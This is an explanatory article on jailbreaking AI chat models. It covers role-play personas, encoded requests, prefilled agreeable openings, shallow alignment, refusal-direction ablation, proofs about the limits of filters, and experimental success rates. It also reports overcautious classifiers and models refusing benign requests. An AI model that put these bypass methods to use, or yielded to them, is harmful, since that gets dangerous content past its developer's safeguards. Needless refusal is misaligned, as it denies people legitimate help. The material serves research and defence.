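# Jailbreaking AI chat models: role-play, encoded requests and the race between attackers and fixes

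## What a direct jailbreak is and what it has to get past

A jailbreak is a message or series of messages with which a user gets an AI chat model to produce something its developer wants it to refuse. Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to decline some requests, including those for help with making weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is direct because the user types it into the chat like any other request, with no need for access to the model's code. In an indirect attack, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads for the user.

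Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot for readers of a detective novel and instructs it never to reveal the murderer. A reader asks who did it, and the chatbot declines. The reader then asks for a short scene in which the inspector, now retired, tells her niece how she solved the case, and the chatbot writes a scene that names the murderer. The reader is asking for the same fact both times, but in the second request a fictional character reveals it in a piece of creative writing, which is something the chatbot is there to produce.

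### The layers between a request and an answer

The publisher's chatbot had little more than one line of instructions to protect its secret. A commercial chat model has much more protection against requests on dangerous subjects, starting with its training.

In AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes how chat models are typically trained. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of low-quality internet text. It can then continue almost any document, but it has also learned much that its developer would rather it had not. The developer next trains it on a much smaller set of ideal assistant answers, which teaches it to follow instructions. Finally, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning pushes the chat model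 towards answers that the second model scores highly. The chat model learns to refuse during these later stages, from examples and preferences that favour declining certain requests.

Refusal training changes how a model tends to respond to a request but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. Developers can try to remove that knowledge by filtering the training data or by making the model "unlearn" it afterwards. NIST warns that filtering may make a model worse at recognising harmful content, and that attackers have extracted supposedly unlearned data.

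The developer of an application can add a system prompt to the trained model. This is a set of instructions in ordinary language, placed ahead of the user's first message, that may give the model a job, a tone and a list of forbidden subjects. The publisher's rule about the murderer was in a system prompt. A system prompt is easy to write and quick to change, but it works only to the extent that training has taught the model to obey it.

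Classifiers can catch harmful requests and answers even when the chat model fails to refuse. A classifier is a separate model, or a detector that reads the main model's internal activity, and it can check both the user's message and the model's answer. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules. The rules permit help with college chemistry homework, but forbid help with synthesising the chemicals under the tightest international weapons controls. Anthropic reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The 86% was for a model with refusal training but no classifiers, so refusal training alone stopped only 14% of the jailbreaks.

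Classifiers block some harmless requests, so deciding how strict to make them is a compromise between letting jailbreaks through and turning away students and researchers. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has a wider "safety margin" than earlier models. SecurityBrief UK reports that it can block a prompt that may well be benign if the classifiers don't clearly identify it as safe. Anthropic later rewrote the rules behind the model's biology classifier, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it. Anthropic says the new version triggers on far fewer benign requests.

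The last layer covers a whole account over time. A provider can keep logs, look for patterns of misuse, limit the number of queries, require proof of identity and ban offenders. One odd conversation may mean nothing, but forty variations on it from the same account in an afternoon suggest that someone is searching for a gap. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives this as the reason the company keeps customers' data for 30 days with that model. The company suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It aims instead to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to quickly detect and stop those that succeed.

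The number of these layers a user faces depends on how they access the model. Someone who downloads a model with openly published weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and runs it at home faces only the refusal training, and can remove even that with further training. An attack success rate measured on such a model is a poor guide to how well the attack would work on a hosted service that runs the same model behind classifiers and account monitoring.

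### One stream of text

An application that uses a language model combines the system prompt, the conversation so far, the latest message and any documents the task requires into a single sequence of tokens. NIST attributes many security weaknesses in these applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. Developers insert markers to show where each speaker begins, and train models to follow them. But the markers are also tokens, and following them is a learned behavior, much like refusing a request.

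Database programmers faced a similar problem decades ago, an attack known as SQL injection. If a program pasted a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor could write commands of their own. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never reads the text as code. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) hoped for the same solution in language models. Seven months later he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture.

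More recent research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, summarised by Willison (2026), found that models identify who is speaking more by the style of a passage than by the markers around it. Models could treat text written in the style of their private reasoning as that reasoning. When the researchers reworded such attacks to remove that style while keeping the meaning the same to a human reader, the average success rate in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%.

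In a direct jailbreak, the model has only the text to go on. It cannot verify a user's claim to be a doctor, or a quoted policy that permits the request, and both arrive as tokens in the same stream as the developer's real rules. Detectors built from language models have the same problem. Willison's 2022 post included an example in which the hostile text also told the detector to report nothing wrong, and this worked. NIST likewise warns that detection systems may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor.

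Separate channels would not end direct jailbreaks, however. They would help against text in documents that is made to look like instructions, and against users who pose as the developer. The reader who asked for a scene with the retired inspector did neither, but made a kind of request the chatbot was supposed to follow, through the right channel. The chatbot failed to recognise that this particular story gave away the secret, and labelling the speakers would not have fixed that.

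### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

The names for these attacks overlap, and authorities disagree about how to define them. Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022, after Riley Goodside showed that instructions in a text submitted to GPT-3 for translation could make the model print something silly instead. In a March 2024 post, Willison complained that people were using the term for jailbreaking. He wrote that prompt injection requires an application that combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself.

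Willison's practical concern was that a detector trained on known jailbreaks may catch a sentimental story containing a forbidden recipe but miss an email that tells a digital assistant to forward its owner's sales figures, because nothing in that email looks forbidden. He also conceded that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap a good deal. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so an injection can jailbreak them.

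OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Real Python reports that OWASP's 2025 entry describes it as one in which the attacker's inputs make the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2023 description tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks, while the 2025 version distinguishes direct from indirect injection more clearly.

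NIST uses the broader term "direct prompting attack" for any attack the main user makes on a model through prompts, including attempts to extract the system prompt or misuse connected tools. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on output. Direct prompt injection is another subset, in which the user's instructions come after higher-trust instructions, such as a system prompt, and compete with them. These categories are not strict, since NIST also lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection.

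Whether the reader of the detective novel carried out a jailbreak depends on the definition. The publisher put the rule about the murderer in a system prompt, so under Willison's definitions the reader carried out a prompt injection but not a jailbreak. Under NIST's definitions, the reader did both. The classification also varies when a user talks a model with no system prompt into explaining how to make a weapon. This is only a jailbreak for Willison, a jailbreak and therefore also a prompt injection for OWASP, and a jailbreak but not a direct prompt injection for NIST.

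From here on, "jailbreak" means a user getting the model to give what its safeguards should have withheld, wherever the rule against it was written. "Direct prompt injection" means the same thing unless otherwise noted, and "indirect prompt injection" means an attack by a third party through material the model reads.

### The main families

| Family | What the user does | In general terms |
|---|---|---|
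| Framings | Wraps the request in a story, role, authority or purpose that makes answering seem acceptable | A character explains something in a scene; the model plays a persona without rules |
| Disguised requests | Changes the surface of the request while the meaning remains recoverable | Ciphers, rare languages, odd characters, innocent-sounding synonyms |
| Fabricated context | Supplies text that poses as something other than the user's own words | An invented policy; a false beginning to the model's answer |
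| Gradual escalation | Spreads the request over several messages | A conversation that starts harmlessly and moves on by small steps |
| Combinations | Joins several of the above | A disguised request inside a role-play |

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) divides single-message attacks more finely, into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and classifies each attack by its dominant mechanism. It treats the attack separately from the hazard, meaning the kind of harm at stake. The same role-play can be used for a request about weapons or one about private data, and a model may refuse the first but comply with the second.

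Attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks. A program can try thousands of variants, or one language model can write jailbreaks for another while a third judges the results. These methods can find jailbreaks that belong to any row of the table. Some searches find strings of characters that no person would think to write.

### How far a jailbreak reaches and how much harm it does

A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, while a narrow one works on only a few. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of a domain's harmful requests. By that measure, its testers found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, and found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The distinction matters because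 somebody who wants to do serious harm usually needs many answers in a row. With a narrow jailbreak, that person has to start searching again at the next step, where whoever monitors the account can see the attempts.

The distinction had large consequences in June 2026. After learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic called the method a narrow potential jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who disputed that the method was a jailbreak and saw the testing as ordinary defensive work. By her account, which Willison quotes, the model refused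 to review deliberately flawed code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the testers then manually turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

Every definition of a jailbreak depends on what the safeguards are supposed to stop, and the disagreement shows that this is a weakness. If Anthropic meant Fable 5 to repair insecure code, the initial refusal was the mistake and the later answer was correct. Tom's Hardware reports that the government withdrew its order after 18 days, once Anthropic had tuned a safety filter to block that one technique.

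A jailbreak's reach is also separate from its severity. In 2024 Willison thought the most common risk from jailbreaking was the "screenshot attack", in which someone tricks a model into saying something embarrassing and publishes the result. He knew of no case where a jailbreak had let someone commit a real crime they could not have committed without it. Models have become far more capable since then, and FAR.AI writes that people have already used them to help plan terrorist attacks and design explosive devices, though these cases may not have involved a jailbreak.

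A model can also stop refusing without giving anything useful. Its answer may look alarming in a screenshot but be too vague or mistaken to work in practice. Tests that count every non-refusal as a success can therefore exaggerate how well an attack works. Maple and colleagues take this criticism from StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark that also scores how specific and convincing an answer is. Companies and hackers also disagree publicly about what counts as a success. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The industry had no common standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a severity scale, which it is developing with partner organisations.

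## Why safety training leaves gaps: theory and its limits

In Anthropic's test, refusal training alone let most jailbreaks through. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers a prominent explanation for such gaps. It traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train chat models, which it calls competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

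A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. These become competing objectives when a user writes a message that the model cannot refuse without producing implausible text and disobeying an instruction. Suppose the user makes a forbidden request and tells the model to open its answer with a cheerful agreement. Training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, and the instruction about the opening looks harmless, so the model follows it. In the text from which the model learned, a refusal rarely follows a cheerful agreement, so the most plausible continuation is the forbidden answer.

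Wei and colleagues tested whether the opening itself made the difference, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming work. GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to seven of them with an agreeable opening, but only two with a plain greeting. Another attack, which told the model to avoid phrases common in refusals, succeeded on eight requests. It succeeded on none when the researchers reversed the rules to encourage apologies. The numbers are small, but they are the paper's best evidence for competing objectives, because each pair of messages differs only in the instruction being tested.

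Mismatched generalization arises because a model's refusal training covers far fewer kinds of text than its first stage of training. The model may learn a rare language or a computer encoding from the internet well enough to follow instructions in it, but nearly all its examples of refusal are in ordinary prose. It may then follow a harmful request in that language or encoding instead of refusing it.

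The researchers tested this with a standard encoding that programs use to send files as text. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo understood little of the encoded requests, and 91% of its answers were unclear. GPT-4 could read them and gave forbidden answers to 34%, so its greater capability made it less safe against this attack.

Most framings exploit competing objectives. Playing a character means following an instruction, and refusing would break character. Dictating the start of the model's answer works the same way. Mismatched generalization predicts attacks that disguise the request with ciphers, rare languages or unusual synonyms, and attacks that ask for odd output formats refusal training never covered. Attacks that combine techniques can exploit both weaknesses at once, and they were the strongest single attacks in the 2023 tests. Wei and colleagues did not test gradual escalation, and listed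 multi-turn conversations as an open question.

The paper argues that making models bigger will not remove either weakness. Competing objectives come from the training goal, not the model's size. OpenAI's published recipe for InstructGPT, on which it based GPT-4, rewards answers that people prefer, but also penalises the model for moving far from its original predictions and for becoming worse at predicting ordinary text. A larger model trained towards the same goal has to make the same trade-off. Mismatched generalization may get worse with size, since each new ability gives users another way to write a request. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions written in one simple cipher, but the paper suggests that GPT-5 might.

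"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" concludes that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which it calls "safety-capability parity". For example, a filter can't flag an encoded request if it can't decode it. The argument is only about scale, so it leaves open whether developers could close the gap by extending refusal training as fast as the model's abilities grow.

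Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack in the tests failed. The training even made the model refuse a harmless control question inside those role-plays. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the 28 attacks worked. Developers replaced the tested models long ago, but the pattern helps explain why jailbreaks return after a fix. The fix covers one form of request and leaves the underlying weakness in place.

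Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expect jailbreaks copied word for word from public sources to be less effective, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. FAR.AI's testers therefore take only the mechanism from a published jailbreak and build a new one around it.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4 or Claude, so their confirmation was indirect. The two categories are also so broad that almost any successful jailbreak can fit one of them in hindsight. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the account a hypothesis and says researchers do not sufficiently understand why particular attacks succeed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining techniques a model can resist individually provide support for mismatched generalization.

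### The first words of an answer

With open-weight models, researchers can compare a chat model with the base model it was built from. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. Given 330 harmful requests, the small Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

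The base model, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal and let the base model continue, that share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The base model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so refusal training could make it look safe just by teaching it how to begin one.

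To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues ran the base model and the chat model over the same harmful answers. At each token they measured how far apart the two models' predictions were, using KL divergence. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. They call this "shallow safety alignment".

A little probability shows why ordinary tests can miss it. The probability of a complete harmful answer is a product:

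P(whole answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Training can reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero by ensuring that the model never produces a harmful first token, even if it would always continue the answer after one. The model then refuses every plain harmful request. But if anything gets it past the first token, the training does nothing to prevent the rest of the answer. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model produced a harmful response in 42.1% of cases. With forty tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

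This also explains why the agreeable opening that Wei and colleagues tested can work. It gets the model to write those first tokens itself. Attacks that automatically search for a string of odd characters usually try to make an affirmative opening as likely as possible, too.

Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training takes the shortcut. First, people who write example answers do not naturally start explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through. Second, reinforcement learning scores the model on answers it has written itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a half-finished harmful answer, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

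Later work attributes the problem to token-by-token training more generally. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that it arises with any of the standard alignment methods. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to the tendency of each word to fit the words before it. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the rest follows almost automatically, leaving training little to correct. The signal that changes the model's weights is therefore strong at the start of the answer and weak later on.

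The tendency these papers explain can be counteracted by different training. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model further on 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts to comply and then turns into a refusal. The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five harmful tokens already in place, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with forty. The model lost little of its general usefulness. The training worked less well against optimised strings of characters, whose success rate on the same 330 requests fell only by about half, from 36.5% to 18.4%.

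Researchers have since found other ways to extend refusals into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly, on average, as standard training did. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models that reason before they answer, and found that their predictions on safety questions stayed far from the base model's throughout the response.

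Shallow refusal is still the usual starting point, though. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes it as a known property of current models and trains the model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. When the researchers overwrote that decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. The training also made the reply itself harder to redirect, but the early decision still had much of the influence that the first words of a refusal had before.

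### The refusal direction

Refusal also leaves a mark inside the model. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. One can think of such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for a set of harmful requests and for a set of harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

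refusal direction = average(harmful requests) − average(harmless requests)

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" examined 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and found, in each model's activations, a single direction that controls refusal. Erasing this direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Asked for the health benefits of yoga, one model replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

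Chat users cannot edit a model's activations directly, but their text can change them. Arditi and colleagues took an optimised string that defeated refusals in one of Alibaba's small Qwen models and attached it to 128 harmful requests. Activity along the refusal direction dropped to about the level for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length had no such effect. The parts of the model that normally contribute most to this direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. The test used only one string and one model, and the researchers warn that their findings may not extend to proprietary systems.

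Their results also suggest that a single direction does not fully account for refusal in every model. After they permanently removed it from the largest Llama 2 chat model, the attack success rate was 62.9% without a system prompt, but 4.4% with the model's default system prompt, which contains explicit safety rules. For the largest Qwen model, the system prompt made almost no difference.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for directions that control refusal, whereas earlier work had used averages. In newer Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, they found several directions that control refusal independently of one another, as well as cones in which every direction controls refusal.

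The two pictures are compatible. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, including responses to hate speech, to incomplete questions and to requests beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction. These directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet pushing the model along any of them had much the same effect, making it refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing information.

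So researchers can control refusal through a single direction, but that direction is a poor description of everything that happens when a model refuses. More recent open models also have such a direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts one from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and checks it in the same way, by adding and removing it.

Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the harm signal remains, as *Minionese* (2026) recounts. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that this signal becomes clearer as a harmful answer goes on, but that it appears mainly at the markers that open the assistant's turn and hardly at all in the words of the answer. A classifier that reads the right part of a model's activity may therefore detect a harmful request that the model failed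 to refuse.

### The impossibility proofs

Several groups, each starting from different assumptions, have tried to prove that better training and better classifiers can never close the gaps.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved source of text:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

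Here P₋ is the ill-behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the small share that belongs to P₋ before any prompt. A prompt changes the shares. If it contains sentences that are much more typical of P₋ than of P₊, the model's continuation will come increasingly from P₋, because each such sentence is further evidence that the text comes from P₋.

How fast it shifts depends on β, which measures how clearly each sentence tells the two sources apart. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a prompt that brings the model's behaviour to within ε of the ill-behaved level, with a length in sentences of

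(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Because α appears inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour rarer does little to stop a determined user. The paper estimates β at between 5 and 20 for models in the Llama family. With those values, training that made the behaviour a thousand times less likely would require at most about one and a half more sentences from the attacker. In an experiment, about three sentences were enough to change the behaviour of a Llama 2 chat model.

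Other defences also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs without making the attack impossible. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour adds length roughly in proportion to its own. If the developer generates n answers and shows the user only the best, the extra length grows with the logarithm of n. In a conversation, the model's own polite refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved source, so the attacker has to write more in total but can spread it over several messages. This is the closest any of these theories comes to explaining gradual escalation.

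The proof requires the ill-behaved source to remain ill-behaved whatever the prompt, and α to be greater than zero, so it does not apply if a developer removes the behaviour completely. It also leaves out classifiers and account bans. The experiments used stand-ins for the two sources and tested traits such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. A few sentences can plausibly bring out attitudes like these, but adopting the persona of a reckless chemist does not give a model correct knowledge of chemistry.

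Wolf and colleagues note that, given this result, limiting the length of prompts could in theory protect a well-aligned model. But they estimated β to be about five times as large in the chat model as in its base model. They conjecture that refusal training generally makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

Filters that check the model's answers have different problems. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a model that can write its answer in any reversible code the user specifies. If the filter does not know the code, any innocent-looking answer could be an encoded version of a forbidden one. To be certain of stopping every forbidden answer, the filter would have to block everything.

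This proof assumes that the model carries out the rewriting accurately. According to the paper, models in 2023 often made mistakes at such tasks, but access to a tool for running code could remove this obstacle. The proof also covers only filters on answers, and a filter on the user's messages might catch the instructions for the rewriting. For that case the paper applies Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that rules out any general procedure for telling from the text of every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property. The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but the long struggle to detect malware suggests that the problem is also hard in practice.

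Glukhov and colleagues also describe mosaic prompts, in which a user assembles a harmful answer from harmless parts. They point out that Isaac Asimov used the idea in fiction as a loophole in the laws that forbid robots to harm people. Several robots each do something innocent, and together their actions poison someone. The reader of the detective novel could similarly ask, in separate conversations, where each suspect was on the night of the murder. Each answer is an ordinary plot detail, but together they show which suspect has no alibi.

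Even if a filter permits only two different answers, a user can instruct the model to use one for yes and the other for no, then extract any secret one bit at a time. Checking each answer separately cannot prevent this, because no single answer contains the whole secret.

Mosaic prompts work only if the user knows which parts to ask for and how to put them together, and the authors acknowledge that the user may lack exactly this knowledge. For example, someone who can assemble a recipe from single letters must already know the recipe. A follow-up paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), measures how much a series of permitted answers reveals about a forbidden one. It shows that guaranteeing a limit on this leakage makes the model less useful.

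Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter with less computing power than the model it protects cannot catch every harmful message. They argue that filters are normally weaker because a developer with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides one in the choice of words of an ordinary-looking message. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and find the harmful instruction inside, but a much faster filter does not, so it cannot tell the message from an innocent one.

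Cryptographers widely assume that such puzzles exist. The assumption about the model is more doubtful, because the model has to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and obey what they contain. Ball and colleagues designed a theoretical model for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They proved that a prompt filter cannot protect some models if it is weaker than they are, but not that any commercial chat model is one of them. They note that a weakness in Ethereum blockchain programs also seemed contrived until a thief used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million.

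A second theorem concerns filtering the model's answers, and holds even for filters more powerful than the model. It applies where harm is hard to recognise from the text, as in a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. The paper acknowledges that a filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe and that a safeguard needs access to the model's internals. Classifiers that read internal activity have some of that access, so the theorem about prompts does not directly rule them out. This does not show they are reliable, but it makes the separate signal for harm promising to monitor.

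### The cost of an attack

These proofs show that a successful prompt exists, or that a filter of a certain kind will miss something, but not how long a real attacker would have to search, so they don't establish that defence is pointless. In response to their own result, Glukhov and colleagues point to computer security, which often uses access controls and user monitoring to manage problems that have no complete solution.

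Timm and colleagues estimate that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varies more than a hundredfold among the four leading models they tested. The impossibility proofs apply equally to all four, so the difference must come from what their developers did. However, the tests excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which a skilled attacker would use.

Even a very low success rate can be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose that each new variant of a jailbreak has a 0.1% chance of success and that the tries are independent. The chance that all of a thousand tries fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, so the chance of at least one success is

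1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The attacker has an even chance of succeeding after about 693 tries. If the developer cuts the success rate of each try to 0.01%, the chance of at least one success in a thousand tries falls to about 9.5%.

An attacker can also repeat a request word for word. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so it can refuse the request one time and answer it the next. When Qi and colleagues sampled answers from the Llama 2 chat model under varied settings, they got harmful ones for 54.9% of requests. After they trained the model to refuse even partway through an answer, the figure fell to 11.3%.

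Real tries are seldom independent. Variants of one story may all fail for the same reason, in which case the thousandth adds almost nothing to the first. Suppose the 0.1% is an average over different requests: for one request in ten, each variant has a 1% chance of success, and for the other nine, none of the variants can work. A thousand tries will almost certainly succeed on the vulnerable request and fail on the others, so the chance of success on a randomly chosen request is about 10%, rather than the 63% that independent tries would give. Dependence between tries can also help attackers, who can learn from near misses which variants are worth developing, so each later try may have a better chance than the one before.

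Account bans limit how many times an attacker can try. If the provider bans an account after twenty tries, the chance of success per account is about 2%, and the attacker needs fifty accounts to make a thousand tries. Each new account may require a payment or proof of identity, and fifty similar accounts may attract attention. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can make a million tries without anyone noticing.

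The 0.1% in this example is an assumption, and theory cannot supply the real figure. Theory can predict that weaknesses are likely to appear in abilities that refusal training does not yet cover, and in requests where a refusal would break an instruction the model normally follows. It can also show which promises a developer should not make, such as that a filter that checks each answer separately will stop someone from piecing together a secret. But how often a jailbreak works and whether the answer is useful to the attacker depend on the particular model and its safeguards, and only testing can establish either.

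## Experiments on role-play, fiction and persuasion

Experimenters measure the effect of a framing by sending a model the same request with and without it and comparing how often the model gives a harmful answer. The result depends heavily on the wording of the comparison message and on who judges the answers, and experiments differ widely in both.

### Assigned personas

*SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection attacks, describes a persona as an instruction for the model to become something that follows different rules, or none. The model's tendency to follow that instruction competes with its tendency to refuse.

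Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, used one question for each of 43 categories of forbidden content. They asked each model every question 45 times, using personas suited to the subject. The personas raised the share of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% for Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% for the open model Vicuna-33B. GPT-4 also judged which answers were harmful. When the researchers labelled 300 answers by hand, they found that it had missed about a third of the harmful ones, so the true rates were probably higher.

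The low starting rates are partly due to mild questions. One example in the paper is about the roles of men and women in society, which a model can answer harmlessly without refusing. The experiment shows how a persona can turn a mild question into a harmful answer, but it is weaker evidence of how often one overcomes a refusal. The highest rates were for promoting xenophobia (96.3%), disinformation (83.0%) and sexism (80.7%), which require an attitude more than expert knowledge. But the researchers also got GPT-4 to give instructions for making drugs and explosives when a person steered the conversation.

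These models are long out of use, and the ready-made personas of that time now rarely work. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) wrote 7,826 harmful requests in six fixed disguises each, including an old role-play template, and sent them to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Of nearly 47,000 attempts per model, 0.17% succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, all from different companies, rated the answer harmful.

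A more unusual persona, that of a drunk person, attracted press attention in September 2026. *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere, 2026) describes three ways of making models write as if they were drunk. The first was a prompt, which any user could type. The other two changed the model itself, either by fine-tuning it on more than 57,000 messages that people had apparently written while drunk or by using reinforcement learning to reward drunk-sounding text. The researchers then tested the models on 100 harmful requests and used a Llama model to judge the responses.

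| Model | Prompted to act drunk | Fine-tuned on drunk text | Rewarded for drunk text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 41% | not tested |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 51% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 63% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 74% | 53% |

Only the first column measures jailbreaks by chat users, because fine-tuning requires the model's weights or a provider's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's safety checks blocked the attempt to fine-tune GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning nearly doubled GPT-4's rate, but it worked less well than the prompt on two of the open models. Both methods were also used in a test of whether models keep secrets. Markovic (2026), in *"Drunk" AI is terrible at keeping secrets*, reports that unaltered GPT-4 rated it acceptable to pass on a confidence in 6% of stories, compared with 54% when prompted to act drunk and 75% after fine-tuning.

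It is less clear that drunkenness was the cause. Telling Llama 2 just to make spelling and grammar mistakes succeeded more often (44%) than telling it to act drunk (31%), but for GPT-3.5 acting drunk worked better (45% against 26%). Fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue with added typing errors also beat drunk text on Mistral, but not on the two Llama models. Shetty and colleagues attribute the effect to a combination of noisy text and uninhibited behaviour. Information Age's *UNSW researchers got AI 'drunk'* (2026) presents it as a general lesson that a seemingly cosmetic change of style weakens a model's guardrails. The experiment supports this for the models tested, but those models date from 2023 and 2024.

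### Fictional and professional settings

A setting changes the apparent purpose of the answer. In fiction, the model is supposedly only narrating a harmful act, and in a professional setting it is supposedly helping someone study or prevent one. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) tested professional and scholarly settings on four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The researchers took 920 harmful requests from two public benchmarks and placed each in an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence task, a security exercise and a historical case study. Without a setting, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With a setting, they refused between 0% and 10.4% on average.

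Part of that fall may be due to the system message, because for three of the four models, the plain requests came with a standard system message that the framed requests lacked. A second experiment kept the system message the same throughout. The researchers divided each framing into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer, and tested every combination.

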